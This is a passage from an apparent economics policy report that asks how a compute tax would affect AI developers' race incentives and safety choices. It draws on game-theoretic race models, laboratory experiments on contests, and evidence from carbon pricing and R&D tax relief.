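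### Keeping a lead or giving it up

In the models so far, each developer makes one choice and cannot react to its rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change their speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold rises at a constant rate g as researchers learn to handle more capable systems. If the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. This risk stays the same or grows as capability rises further above the threshold.

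In the cautious equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh study, the firm that is behind always races. The leader may race for a while and then pause until either its rival or the safety threshold catches up. Once the firms are level and at the threshold, both advance at the same speed as the threshold.

Which equilibria exist depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose that each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate a, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers them at rate b. The danger from racing is a disaster rate, averaged in a way that reflects its effect on profits. There are two cutoffs:

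lower cutoff = (1 − g)·(a − b)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)·a

Below the lower cutoff, both firms make more money by racing together than by slowing down together, so lasting restraint is not an equilibrium. Above the upper cutoff, a leader at the safety threshold would slow down even if its rival never did, so racing everywhere is not an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, either lasting restraint or racing everywhere can be an equilibrium. Each firm would prefer that both slow down, but a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing only loses its lead.

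In Fudenberg and Koh's example of this middle range, the leader starts at the safety threshold, 0.1 units of capability ahead of its rival. If it slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, its expected profit is 0.3396 times its initial profit. If it races from the start, its expected profit is 0.3448 times its initial profit. The leader therefore races from the start, although the difference is only about 1.5 per cent.

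Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in this model, widening the capability gap never makes a racing leader pause and can make a pausing leader race. A leader that pauses lets its rival catch up and so loses the extra profit from its lead, which is greater when the lead is larger. This suggests that a tax that widened the leader's capability gap could make a pause less likely.

In their other paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a larger lead can instead make the leader more willing to stop. In that model, a firm that stops developing can never restart, and there is no further danger once both have stopped. If the follower has already stopped, the leader can stop too and keep its lead permanently. Under the paper's assumptions, the less advanced the stopped follower is, the less the leader gains from continuing, because it already has most of the market.

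In one of the paper's examples, firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with their own capability, and the disaster rate rises as the more advanced firm progresses. With the paper's parameters, a leader whose rival never started would stop at a capability of about 1.9. Two closely matched firms might continue to about 3.5, where the disaster rate is almost twice as high.

These results differ because the leader loses its lead by being cautious in the first paper but not in the second. In *Racing to the Precipice*, too, a leader can use up its lead on safety and still win. A larger lead is therefore more likely to make a developer cautious if the developer can keep at least part of that lead while being careful. A long safety test before release might allow this, but halting all research while a rival continues would not.

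A tax could also encourage restraint without changing the lead. Suppose a is 2, b is 1 and g is 0.5, and the disaster rate is a constant 0.9 above the safety threshold. This rate lies between the two cutoffs, 0.5 and 1, so racing and restraint are both possible. If a tax cut each firm's compute by a sixth, and speed were proportional to the square root of compute, the firms' top speed would fall from 1 to 0.91. The cutoffs would fall to 0.41 and 0.83, both below the disaster rate, so racing everywhere would no longer be an equilibrium.

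But this calculation assumes the tax does not slow safety research. If the safety threshold also rose 9 per cent more slowly, the upper cutoff would fall only to 0.91 and racing would still be an equilibrium. An exemption for safety research might therefore matter more than the tax's effect on the lead, though it would also give developers a reason to label ordinary research as safety work.

Fudenberg and Koh also differ from Armstrong and colleagues on the effect of information about rivals. Prompt information helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms can respond to it, whereas firms in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot reward a rival's restraint. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, a firm that breaks an agreement to go slowly can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of danger, restraint can last only if this delay is short enough.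 Records from a compute tax could help firms detect cheating if the government released them quickly, although compute is only a rough guide to capability.

A lead can also protect a developer that agrees to hold back. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models restraint between two countries, where a lead gives the leading country time to respond to cheating because the follower must first close the gap. The model doesn't link the size of the lead to the chance of winning a race, but the paper notes that if a wider lead also made the leader more likely to win, the two effects would work in opposite directions.

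### How much a head start is worth

In the main scenario of Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent if labs race, which takes 18 months, and 6 per cent if they follow a common rule, which takes 69 months. Gan attributes the difference to how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, labs accept the delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.0025, where a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A racing lab requires a reduction of 0.083, mostly because the delay would lower its chances of winning the prize.

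All the racing labs in Gan's main scenario are in the same position, so the paper doesn't directly show how a lead changes their behaviour. It does show that, in a race between three labs, one that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

In Gan's payoff formula, a lead also reduces the leader's reward for hurrying and increases the laggard's. In Gan's main scenario, there are two labs and the prize is worth three times what each lab would have without it. If the labs are level, arriving a month earlier raises each one's expected payoff by about 2.3 per cent through a better chance of winning. If one lab is 8.6 months ahead, the gain is about 1.7 per cent for the leader and 2.5 per cent for the laggard.

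*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has a similar pattern. It models two countries that can each race or observe a moratorium, and how much racing helps depends on technological uncertainty. Suppose a country that races alone, while the other observes the moratorium, multiplies its odds of winning by about 2.7. If the two countries have equal capabilities, racing alone would raise a country's chance of winning from 50 to 73 per cent. If one is far enough ahead to win 90 per cent of the time under a moratorium, racing alone would raise its chance only to 96 per cent, while the laggard could raise its own from 10 to 23 per cent.

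The number of labs makes a larger difference in Gan's model. With two racing labs instead of three, each puts 11 per cent of its compute into capability research instead of 50 per cent. The race lasts 27.7 months and the probability of catastrophe falls to 53 per cent. This suggests that a tax that drove one of three labs out of the race could do more for safety than one that moderately widened the leader's margin. However, these figures come from a hypothetical scenario and depend heavily on how large the labs think the prize is.

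A uniform cut in compute might not slow the labs in Gan's model at all. Each lab's research pace depends on its total compute multiplied by the share it uses for research. If a tax reduced every lab's compute by a sixth, each could restore its old pace by raising that share from 50 to 60 per cent. The labs would do this because the extra research compute would come from serving customers, and Gan leaves customer revenue out of their payoff.

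Real labs need that revenue, so they would probably make up less of the loss. If they kept the research share at 50 per cent, the race would last 19 months and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 per cent. Even this improvement relies on Gan's assumption that safety learning depends on the share of compute a lab devotes to it, not the amount. If the amount mattered, the tax would slow safety research too.

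### When a laggard gambles

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a desperate laggard can cause a disaster only if it wins, and the most capable team always wins when capabilities are public. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops both assumptions. It models two states racing to use a technology, such as an AI weapon, that could harm them both.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and in each period it has some chance of reaching the next level. It can wait, or use any version of the technology up to its current level. More capable versions are more likely to win. Until a state reaches the third level and masters the technology, a version at the limit of its knowledge is also more likely to cause a disaster than one it understands better. In one of the paper's examples, the probability of disaster is 11 per cent for a version at the limit and 1 per cent for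 a better-understood one. A laggard that catches up can therefore get the same performance with much less danger.

Whether the laggard waits depends on two things. One is enmity, which again measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster. The other is the chance that the laggard's less advanced technology settles the race when the laggard uses it, whether by winning or by causing a disaster. Stafford and colleagues multiply the two and compare the result with two thresholds:

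| Enmity × chance of settling the race | What the laggard does | Which is more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Above the upper threshold | Gambles on risky technology | One state ahead |
| Between the thresholds | Waits until it has caught up | A tie |
| At or below the lower threshold | Waits until one side has mastered the technology | Neither carries any risk |

The lower threshold is twice the disaster risk of the better-understood version, or 0.02 in the example above. If enmity is 0.1 and the laggard's technology would settle the race 12 per cent of the time, the product is 0.012, which is below the threshold, so nobody takes any risk. The upper threshold depends on the other parameters. The pattern in the table also holds only if the better-understood version is safe enough, the riskier one is neither very safe nor very dangerous, and progress is either slow enough or fast enough. Stafford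 and colleagues found similar results for many other parameter values.

A trailing developer is most dangerous when it hates to lose and still has a realistic chance of winning by cutting corners on safety. If it falls much further behind, it may give up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also found that fear of falling behind led people to take risks.

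By inference, a tax that widened the gap could push a close follower far enough back that it takes more risks, or push a struggling laggard out of contention. A moderate tax seems more likely to increase risk-taking, because it would leave a capable laggard with most of its compute. This danger may be smaller among companies than among states, since a company that loses a race can often still make money. Rival states are also unlikely to impose the same tax, so a tax in a race between them would probably not be uniform.

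Stafford and colleagues' results also suggest that spending the tax revenue on safety research could make a disaster more likely. In their illustration, enmity is 0.3 and the riskiest version of the technology a state can use has a 25 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Neither state uses that version. If research reduced the risk to 15 per cent, both would use it as soon as they could, and the overall chance of disaster would rise. Large enough improvements would make the race safer again. Safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high, because states may already be using their riskiest technology.

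### From compute ratios to leads

A 20 per cent tax changes the example's compute ratio from 4 to 3.33 if the leader's elasticity is 2 and the laggard's budget is fixed. The ratio stays at 4 in the Tullock contest, and rises to about 4.6 if investors also cut the laggard's budget by a fifth. The models of caution need a lead in capability or in months. The table converts the three outcomes, using the natural logarithm for one measure of capability and Gan's formula for arrival dates:

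| Outcome | Compute ratio | Capability gap, if capability is the square root of compute | Capability gap, if capability is the logarithm of compute | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 8.6 |
| Leader's elasticity is 2 | 3.33 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 7.8 |
| Tullock contest | 4.00 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 8.8 |
| Investors cut the laggard's budget | 4.59 | 0.93 | 1.52 | 9.9 |

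If capability is the square root of compute, the capability gap shrinks in all three cases, even when the compute ratio rises. If capability is the logarithm of compute, the gap depends only on the ratio, so it shrinks in the first case, stays the same in the second and grows in the third. The lead in months shrinks in the first case and grows in the other two.

If the capability gap before the tax is worth half a unit in Armstrong and colleagues' model and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With the tax, that chance is 62, 54 or 53 per cent in the three cases if capability is the square root of compute, and 57, 50 or 45 per cent if it is the logarithm. When investors cut the laggard's budget, whether the tax raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on how capability grows with compute.

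Other powers of compute give results between these two. When investors cut the laggard's budget, the capability gap grows if capability rises with compute to a power below about 0.28, and shrinks if the power is higher. The model of caution requires a scale on which one unit is the capability a developer gives up to be completely safe, and nobody has measured capability on that scale. The experiments behind Jensen and colleagues' power law measured performance on particular tasks.

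In Gan's contest, the tax barely changes the leader's incentive to hurry. Before the tax, arriving a month earlier improves the leader's chance of winning enough to raise its expected payoff by 1.71 per cent. After the tax, the increase is 1.77, 1.69 or 1.62 per cent in the three cases. The changes are larger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but a fall in enmity from 1 to 0.75 would offset even the worst of them.

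## Laboratory experiments: how people behave when behind or short of funds

Most of the models so far assume that developers work out the best response to their rivals. In laboratory experiments, researchers have tested whether people do this when competing for small sums of money. Some of these experiments also show how people behave when they are behind or have less to spend.

### Safe and Unsafe moves in an AI race

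For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each person ran an imaginary technology company in a race against one rival. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

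Players also earned a few points each round. Each received 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player received 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

At the end of the race, the winner, but not the loser, might suffer a setback and lose all its points from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner that had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

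People chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more caution at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect 27 each at the 60 per cent maximum and 7 each at the 90 per cent maximum.

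Attitudes to risk did not explain these choices. Before the race, each person picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

### The rival's last move and the state of the race

The rival's last move was a much better predictor. The table applies the paper's most detailed statistical model to someone assumed to choose Unsafe half the time when the players are level and have both just chosen Safe. The other figures depend on that assumption.

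| Moves in the last round | Chance of Unsafe, one step behind | Level | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| Own move Unsafe, rival's Safe | 41% | 45% | 49% |
| Own move Safe, rival's Unsafe | 66% | 65% | 63% |
| Both Unsafe | 65% | 69% | 73% |

When the players are level, an Unsafe move by the rival raises the chance of an Unsafe reply by 15 to 24 percentage points. Being behind has a smaller and less consistent effect. It makes an Unsafe move more likely if the player's own last move was Safe, but less likely if that move was Unsafe. The effect in the top row is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out each player's first-round move. The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

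Players got ahead by choosing Unsafe, so those who like that option will tend to be in front and to keep choosing it. This could hide any tendency for a lead to make players more cautious. Lasting differences between pairs could also exaggerate the effect of the rival's last move. In the main analysis, when the players are level and the player's own last move was Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplies the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. In another analysis that allows for differences between pairs, the figure is about 1.3. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these findings as exploratory and warn against treating them as cause and effect.

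The experiment also differs from most of the race models in who bears the risk. A setback hurt only the winner, so the results are weak evidence of how people behave when one company's carelessness could harm everyone.

### A model of players who copy success

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread because players copy them. The model has four strategies:

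- Always choose Safe.
- Always choose Unsafe.
- Start with Safe, then copy the rival's previous move.
- Start with Unsafe, then copy the rival's previous move.

A player using strategy B compares its expected payoff, f_B, with the payoff f_A of someone using strategy A. It switches to A with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_A − f_B)))

Here β determines how strongly payoffs influence the choice. Players also occasionally switch at random.

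When β is 2, players almost always copy the more successful strategy. The most common strategy is then "Always Unsafe" at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, and starting with Unsafe before copying the rival's moves at 60 per cent. At 90 per cent, most players start with Safe and then copy the rival's moves. Against an Unsafe rival, they stay half a step behind throughout, so they lose the race but never risk a setback.

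With β at 2, however, the model predicts almost no Unsafe moves at 90 per cent, whereas people chose Unsafe more than half the time. The version that fits best has a β of 0.01 and a 5 per cent chance of switching at random. At that β, a player switches to a strategy worth 10 points more only 52.5 per cent of the time, so the model matches the data largely by making players' choices close to random. It also can't explain why being behind might matter, because none of its four strategies depends on who is ahead.

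### Rivals with unequal budgets

In *‘Doggedness’ or ‘disengagement’?*, Hargreaves Heap, Ramalingam and colleagues (2015) studied contests between teams of three students. In each of 20 periods, two teams contributed tokens to a Tullock contest for a prize of 120 tokens. Every token contributed also paid half a token to each member of the team. In theory, each team should have contributed 20 tokens regardless of its budget, and even the poorest teams had 60.

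| Budgets of the poorer and richer teams | Predicted contribution of each | Poorer team's contribution | Richer team's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 and 150 | 20 | 87 | 87 |
| 120 and 180 | 20 | 88 | 108 |
| 60 and 240 | 20 | 32 | 125 |

When inequality was moderate, the poorer teams contributed 73 per cent of their budgets, compared with 58 per cent for teams with equal budgets. This extra effort disappeared when inequality was high. The richest teams contributed no more than teams with the same budget and no rival. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues call this disengagement.

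Teams with 150 tokens contributed 75 on average even without a rival, presumably because contributions helped their teammates. Rivalry was therefore not the main reason that teams contributed so much more than predicted.

In the most unequal contests, both teams contributed just over half of what they had, so the richer team contributed about four times as much as the poorer one. If AI developers also spent a fixed share of their money on compute, a 20 per cent tax would reduce each one's compute by a sixth and leave the compute ratio unchanged. The Tullock contest gives the same result, but here nobody has to calculate a best response.

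People don't always spend a fixed share, though. In *The effects of conflict budget on the intensity of conflict*, Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019) gave contestants low, medium or high budgets without changing the predicted bid. Bids rose from the low to the medium budget, then fell at the high one.

### Limits on bids

Participants in the team contests had budgets large enough to make the predicted contribution, so those experiments don't show what people do when they can't afford to spend as much as they would like. Experiments that cap bids come closer to showing this. Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022), in *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, tested Che and Gale's prediction that a strict cap encourages the weaker side and raises total spending. They ran all-pay auctions with 240 participants in Bonn, in which the prize was worth 180 to the strong player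 and 60 to the weak one.

| Highest bid allowed | Strong player's average bid: predicted | Observed | Weak player's average bid: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (no effective cap) | 30 | 33.3 | 10 | 12.4 |
| 53 | 30 | 35.2 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 29 | 29 | 25.2 | 29 | 20.2 |

The strict cap encouraged weak players, whose average bid rose from 12.4 to 20.2. But strong players bid less than predicted, so total spending hardly changed.

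With a cap of 29, both players should always have bid the maximum. Weak players did so 68 per cent of the time and bid nothing 22 per cent of the time, which casts some doubt on the assumption that a cash-constrained laggard always spends its whole budget. However, weak players had little reason to bid the maximum. It earned them 6.2 units of the experiment's currency on average, while no other bid earned more than 3.0, a difference worth about 5 euro cents. Strong players had much more to gain and bid the maximum 84 per cent of the time. In the running example of the Tullock contest, the laggard's last unit of compute is worth four times its price, so the laggard has a much stronger reason to spend everything.

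### Does a leader ease off when its rival weakens?

In the Tullock contest, the leader buys less compute after the tax partly because the laggard has become a weaker rival. *Behavior in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Waligora, 2016) reports joint experiments with Bettina Rockenbach that show how people respond to a rival's spending. Pairs of students competed 20 times for a prize of 20 tokens and guessed each time how much the other would spend.

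With equal costs, each player should have spent 5 tokens. The average was 6.5, because people tended to spend whatever they expected their rival to spend. When they expected a rival to spend 10, they typically spent about 10 too, although the best response is about 4. Giving them a calculator that showed the best response made no difference. In a related experiment, direct hints raised the share of best responses to only about 20 per cent.

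Matching also leads people to ease off against a weaker rival, but not necessarily by the amount theory predicts. In the running example, the tax reduces the laggard's compute from 1 unit to 0.83. A leader that matched this cut unit for unit would go from 4 units to 3.83, and the compute ratio would rise to 4.6. If it instead kept four times as much compute as the laggard, it would cut to 3.33 units, as in the theory.

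Llorente-Saguer and colleagues also found that strong players bid less after facing a low bid. Without an effective cap, they bid about 3 less for every 10 less that their previous opponent had bid.

A leader might ease off less if it also has lower costs. In some of Waligora's experiments, one player had lower costs, getting up to four times as many lottery tickets per token as the other. In theory, both should still have spent the same number of tokens, but low-cost players spent more than they expected their rivals to spend, and high-cost players gave up more often when the difference in costs was larger.

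### Falling behind in a longer race

Experiments on patent races suggest that players who fall behind may spend less. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, people invested most in research when they were level, less when they were ahead and least when they were behind. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022) describes an earlier patent-race experiment by the economist Daniel Zizzo, in which each player's budget was half the value of the prize. Leaders clearly outspent their rivals only after a large gap had opened.

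This doesn't necessarily conflict with the idea that laggards take more risks. Catching up cost money in the patent races, whereas in the AI race an Unsafe move helped a player catch up and also paid more immediately. A cash-constrained AI developer may face both situations, because it can't buy more compute but can still release a model after less testing. A compute tax would make skipping tests more tempting if the tests used a lot of compute, because skipping them would then save more money.

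### An experiment to test the tax

None of these experiments raised the cost of effort for both sides at once, as a uniform tax would. The players were individuals or small teams competing for a few pounds or euros, and they got their budgets from the experimenters rather than from investors they had to convince. A company has more at stake and can pay analysts to work out its best response, although its managers may still watch their rivals and match them.

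A direct test could use the running example with every amount multiplied by ten. Two people, one with 100 tokens and the other with 10, would compete in a Tullock contest for 250 tokens and keep whatever they didn't spend. Half the pairs would pay 1 token per unit of compute, and the other half would pay 2, with the extra token going to the experimenters as a tax. In theory, the richer player would buy 40 units at the lower price and 20 at the higher one, while the poorer player would buy 10 and 5, so the richer player would have 80 per cent of the compute at either price.

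The tax in this design is 100 per cent because the effect of a 20 per cent tax would be hard to detect. If the richer player's elasticity were 2, a 20 per cent tax would reduce its share of the compute from 80 to 77 per cent. If the standard deviation of this share across pairs were 15 percentage points, researchers would need about 370 pairs at each price for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. A 100 per cent tax would reduce the share to 67 per cent, and about 20 pairs at each price would be enough.

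Two comparison groups would help explain the results. In one, both players would have 100 tokens, which would show whether the shortage of money mattered. In the other, the richer player would face a computer that always bought 10 units. The richer player's best response to the higher price alone would be to buy about 25 units instead of 40. If the player bought even less against a human rival, that would suggest the extra cut was a response to the rival's weakened position.

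To study safety, the experimenters could give one player a head start. They would choose that player at random, regardless of budget, so that neither wealth nor willingness to take risks determined who was ahead. Players would divide their compute between winning and preventing an accident that would wipe out both players' earnings. Comparing their choices at the two prices, with and without a head start, would show whether the tax made people more careful and how much of the change came from the size of the lead.

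A final version could add an investor, a third person who learns the tax rate, decides how much money to give the poorer player and receives a share of any prize. In theory, the tax alone gives the investor no reason to cut the poorer player's budget, so the experiment would test whether investors cut it anyway.

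## Studies of other taxes: how constrained firms respond

Nobody has studied a general compute tax in operation. The closest evidence comes from studies of carbon prices, tax relief for research, and patent races between firms with different amounts of cash. These studies show whether firms short of money respond more or less than others. They also help check whether the elasticity is one, as a fixed budget implies.

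### Carbon prices: cutting emissions or moving them

Since 1991 Sweden has taxed the fossil fuel that factories burn for heat. *The Effect of Carbon Pricing on Firm Emissions* (Martinsson, Strömberg and colleagues, 2023) uses records from about 4,000 manufacturing firms between 1990 and 2015. It relates changes in each firm's emissions per krona of sales to changes, over the previous three years, in the firm's cost of emitting a little more. Because of exemptions and later reforms, firms faced different rates at the same time, which helps separate the effect of the tax from changes that affected all of Swedish industry.

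Their average estimate was about 2, with a higher number meaning a stronger response. To see whether finance mattered, they split the firms by size, by age and by dividends, treating smaller firms, younger firms and those that paid lower dividends as more constrained. The three splits gave these ranges for 1996 to 2015:

| Sectors | Less constrained firms | More constrained firms |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.1 to 2.9 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
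| Those where cutting emissions is expensive | 2.1 to 3.6 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Those with low emissions | About 4 | About 4 |

Across all sectors, the estimates for constrained firms are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Martinsson and colleagues attribute the pattern to the cost of cleaner equipment. When cutting emissions requires a large investment, a firm that can't raise the money keeps its old equipment and pays the tax.

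Results from the financial crisis give this explanation some support. In 2008 and 2009 the estimates for less constrained firms fell from between 2.5 and 3.2 to about 1, and those for constrained firms fell from about 1 to around zero. But sales also fell in those years, so tight credit may not be the only cause. A comparison of listed and private firms fits the explanation less well. Even in low-emission sectors, where finance should matter little, the estimate was 7.5 for firms in stock-market-listed groups and 3.9 for private ones.

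These numbers are not ordinary price elasticities. The main equation is, in simplified form:

change in ln(E/Y) = β × change in ln(1 − C)

Here E/Y is emissions per krona of sales, C is the marginal cost of emissions as a share of sales, and β is the estimate in the table. Suppose C is 1 per cent and the tax rises by 20 per cent. The share of sales left after paying for emissions falls from 99 to 98.8 per cent, a drop of about 0.2 per cent. If β is 2, emissions per krona fall by about 0.4 per cent, so the ordinary price elasticity is about 0.02. The differences in β between groups of firms are informative, but a β of 2 is not comparable to an elasticity of 2 for compute.

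Martinsson and colleagues also calculate that manufacturing emissions in 2015 would have been about 30 per cent higher without carbon pricing. That figure looks doubtful because their printed formula adds an effect measured in logarithms directly to the level of emissions per krona, which averages only 0.0049 kilograms. This makes the effect look far larger than the main equation implies.

Another difference is that the study measures emissions per krona of sales, so a firm that cut emissions only by producing less would appear not to have responded. An AI developer with a fixed budget might buy 17 per cent less compute, lose 17 per cent of its sales and show no change in compute per unit of sales. The Swedish results are therefore evidence about how firms change their methods, not about how much they buy in total.

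They also show why the tax on the next unit matters more than the total bill. In 1991 and 1992 a cap limited each firm's carbon tax to a fixed percentage of its sales. Among the highest-emitting sectors, firms that had reached the cap paid a lot of tax but owed nothing for extra emissions. Their emissions per krona rose by about 18 per cent, while those of firms below the cap hardly changed. A similar cap on a compute tax would make the next chip tax-free for developers with the most compute relative to their sales, which might include some laggards with few customers.

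Firms can also respond to a carbon price by moving production. In 2013 California began requiring large industrial plants to hold a permit for each ton of greenhouse gas they emitted. Bartram, Hou and Kim (2021), in *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, studied 2,806 American plants belonging to 511 listed firms from 2010 to 2015. They compared the change in emissions at Californian plants with the change at plants elsewhere, separately for firms they classed as financially constrained and unconstrained.

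Bartram and colleagues found that constrained firms cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33 per cent relative to their plants in other states. Part of that gap arose because emissions at the plants in other states rose by 29 per cent relative to plants of constrained firms with no Californian operations. With controls for industry trends and other firm characteristics, the two figures were 28 and 18 per cent. Unconstrained firms did not clearly change their emissions in California or elsewhere. Constrained firms' total emissions rose by as much as 21 per cent, although California intended the policy to reduce emissions.

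Bartram and colleagues argue that a firm with plenty of money already runs all its profitable plants, and keeps running each one as long as it still makes a profit after paying for permits. A constrained firm can't afford to run all its profitable plants at full capacity, so it prioritizes the most profitable ones. When permits make a Californian plant less profitable than one in Texas, it moves production to Texas. Consistent with this, constrained firms had more spare capacity and moved emissions mainly to plants that did similar work.

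The same reasoning applies to a developer choosing between projects. Suppose a project using compute returns 1.50 for each 1 spent, and one using only researchers returns 1.40. A developer with enough money for one project chooses compute. After a 20 per cent tax, the compute project returns 1.25, so the developer switches to researchers and buys no compute. A richer developer funds both projects before and after the tax, because both return more than they cost. Here the tax reduces the constrained developer's compute by much more than it would if that developer had a fixed compute budget.

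The Californian result is less useful for predicting whether developers would move their computing abroad. If only one country taxed compute, rich and poor developers alike could save money by renting chips elsewhere. The evidence is weaker than the number of plants suggests, because only 70 firms had plants both in California and in other states. Bartram and colleagues tested six measures of financial constraint separately. The relative cut in California was significant at the 5 per cent level with four of them, and the increase elsewhere was significant at the looser 10 per cent level with three.

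### Research tax relief and the elasticity of one

Tax relief for research has the opposite effect to a compute tax, since it lowers the price of something developers buy to innovate. Britain has given small and medium-sized firms more generous relief than large ones since the early 2000s. In 2008 it doubled the asset limit for the more generous relief from €43 million to €86 million. Qualifying firms could then deduct an extra 75 per cent of their research spending from taxable profits, compared with an extra 30 per cent for large firms.

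*Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2022) compared firms just below the new limit with firms just above it. It used each firm's assets in 2007, before the change, so firms could not easily have adjusted their size to qualify. The two groups had similar patenting records before the reform, which makes the comparison close to an experiment.

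Firms below the limit later filed about 0.05 more patents a year, compared with an earlier average of 0.066. Being below the limit in 2007 raised a firm's chance of qualifying by only about 35 percentage points, so the effect on a firm that did qualify must have been larger. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimate it at 0.147 patents a year, which would more than triple the average.

The relief reduced the user cost of research, roughly the yearly after-tax cost of each pound of accumulated research, from 0.19 to 0.15. Dividing the percentage change in research spending by the percentage change in this cost gives an elasticity of 4.1. The elasticity for patents is 3.9. Statistical tests reject elasticities below 1.4 for research and below 2 for patents.

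The main estimates are less certain than those limits suggest. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues put the elasticity of research at about 2.6 in the 2016 version of their paper. The version published in 2023 keeps the lower limit of 2 for patents. Earlier studies, mostly of larger firms, typically found elasticities of research between 1 and 2.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues attribute the strong response to financing limits. They measured how much cash firms in each industry typically held relative to their capital, and found a significant effect on patents only in industries where this ratio was below the median. Research spending followed the same pattern. Other industry-level measures, including dependence on outside finance, gave similar results.

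But a fixed research budget would produce an elasticity of one, not four. When the user cost fell from 0.19 to 0.15, a firm that kept its budget the same after tax relief could have done about 27 per cent more research. An elasticity of 4.1 implies about three and a half times as much. To do that, the firm would have had to more than double its research spending, even after subtracting the relief, and would have needed money from another source.

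Some of the money may have come from the government. A loss-making firm that qualified for the small-firm relief could claim a cash payment, while a large one could not. The policy therefore gave cash to some firms that were short of it, as well as making research cheaper. Firms may also have moved money from elsewhere, as in the example of the two projects. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found little sign that physical capital grew, and suggest that firms may have replaced some equipment spending with research. Lenders and investors may also have become more willing to provide money once the relief had made research more profitable.

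If a tax worked like the relief in reverse, it could hurt a constrained laggard much more than the fixed-budget calculation suggests. With constant elasticities, the compute ratio changes as follows:

new compute ratio = old compute ratio × (1 + t)^(laggard's elasticity − leader's elasticity)

The next table applies this to the running example, with a 20 per cent tax and an initial ratio of 4. It shows results with the leader's elasticity at the low and high ends of the usual range for research by larger firms.

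| Laggard's elasticity | Ratio if the leader's elasticity is 1 | Ratio if the leader's elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed budget) | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 1.4 (lower limit for research) | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 2.6 (2016 estimate) | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| 4.1 (2022 estimate) | 7.0 | 5.9 |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for the laggard. A compute tax would not take away a cash payment like the one loss-making British firms received. The relief also covered wages and materials but not capital equipment, and firms may adjust their use of computing power differently. The British firms were much smaller than any leading AI developer, and the reform came during the financial crisis, when credit was unusually scarce. The crisis can't explain the whole response, though, since the effect on patents was still strong in 2015.

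A 2015 meta-analysis by Castellacci and Lie also found that R&D tax credits have a stronger average effect on research spending at smaller firms, according to Gjymshana's *R&D tax credits, innovative activity and the targeting approach*, a study of a French credit for such firms. The finding supports the direction of the British result but not its size, and small firms may respond strongly for reasons other than a shortage of cash.

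### Cash and the odds of winning

The carbon and research studies look at what firms do, not at whether a rival overtakes them. Schroth and Szalay (2010), in *Cash Breeds Success*, examined how money affects the outcome of patent races. In their model, each firm pays a fixed cost to enter and then chooses how much effort to put into research. The first to make the discovery wins the patent. If firm i exerts effort aᵢ, its chance of winning is:

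aᵢ^α / (a₁^α + … + aₙ^α)

Here α is between 0 and 1. This is the general Tullock formula with a low value of R, so effort has diminishing returns.

In the model of Hoffmann and colleagues, a firm without enough cash to cover the fixed cost has to borrow the rest in return for a share of the prize, which weakens its effort. A firm with more cash gives away less of the prize, so it works harder and wins more often, and its rivals win less often.

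A tax is easy to add to Schroth and Szalay's model, which does not include one. Suppose the compute needed to enter the race costs 1 before tax and a firm has 0.50 in cash. A 20 per cent tax raises the amount it must borrow from 0.50 to 0.70, an increase of 40 per cent. A rival with at least 1.20 in cash borrows nothing with or without the tax, and its effort doesn't depend on the entry cost.

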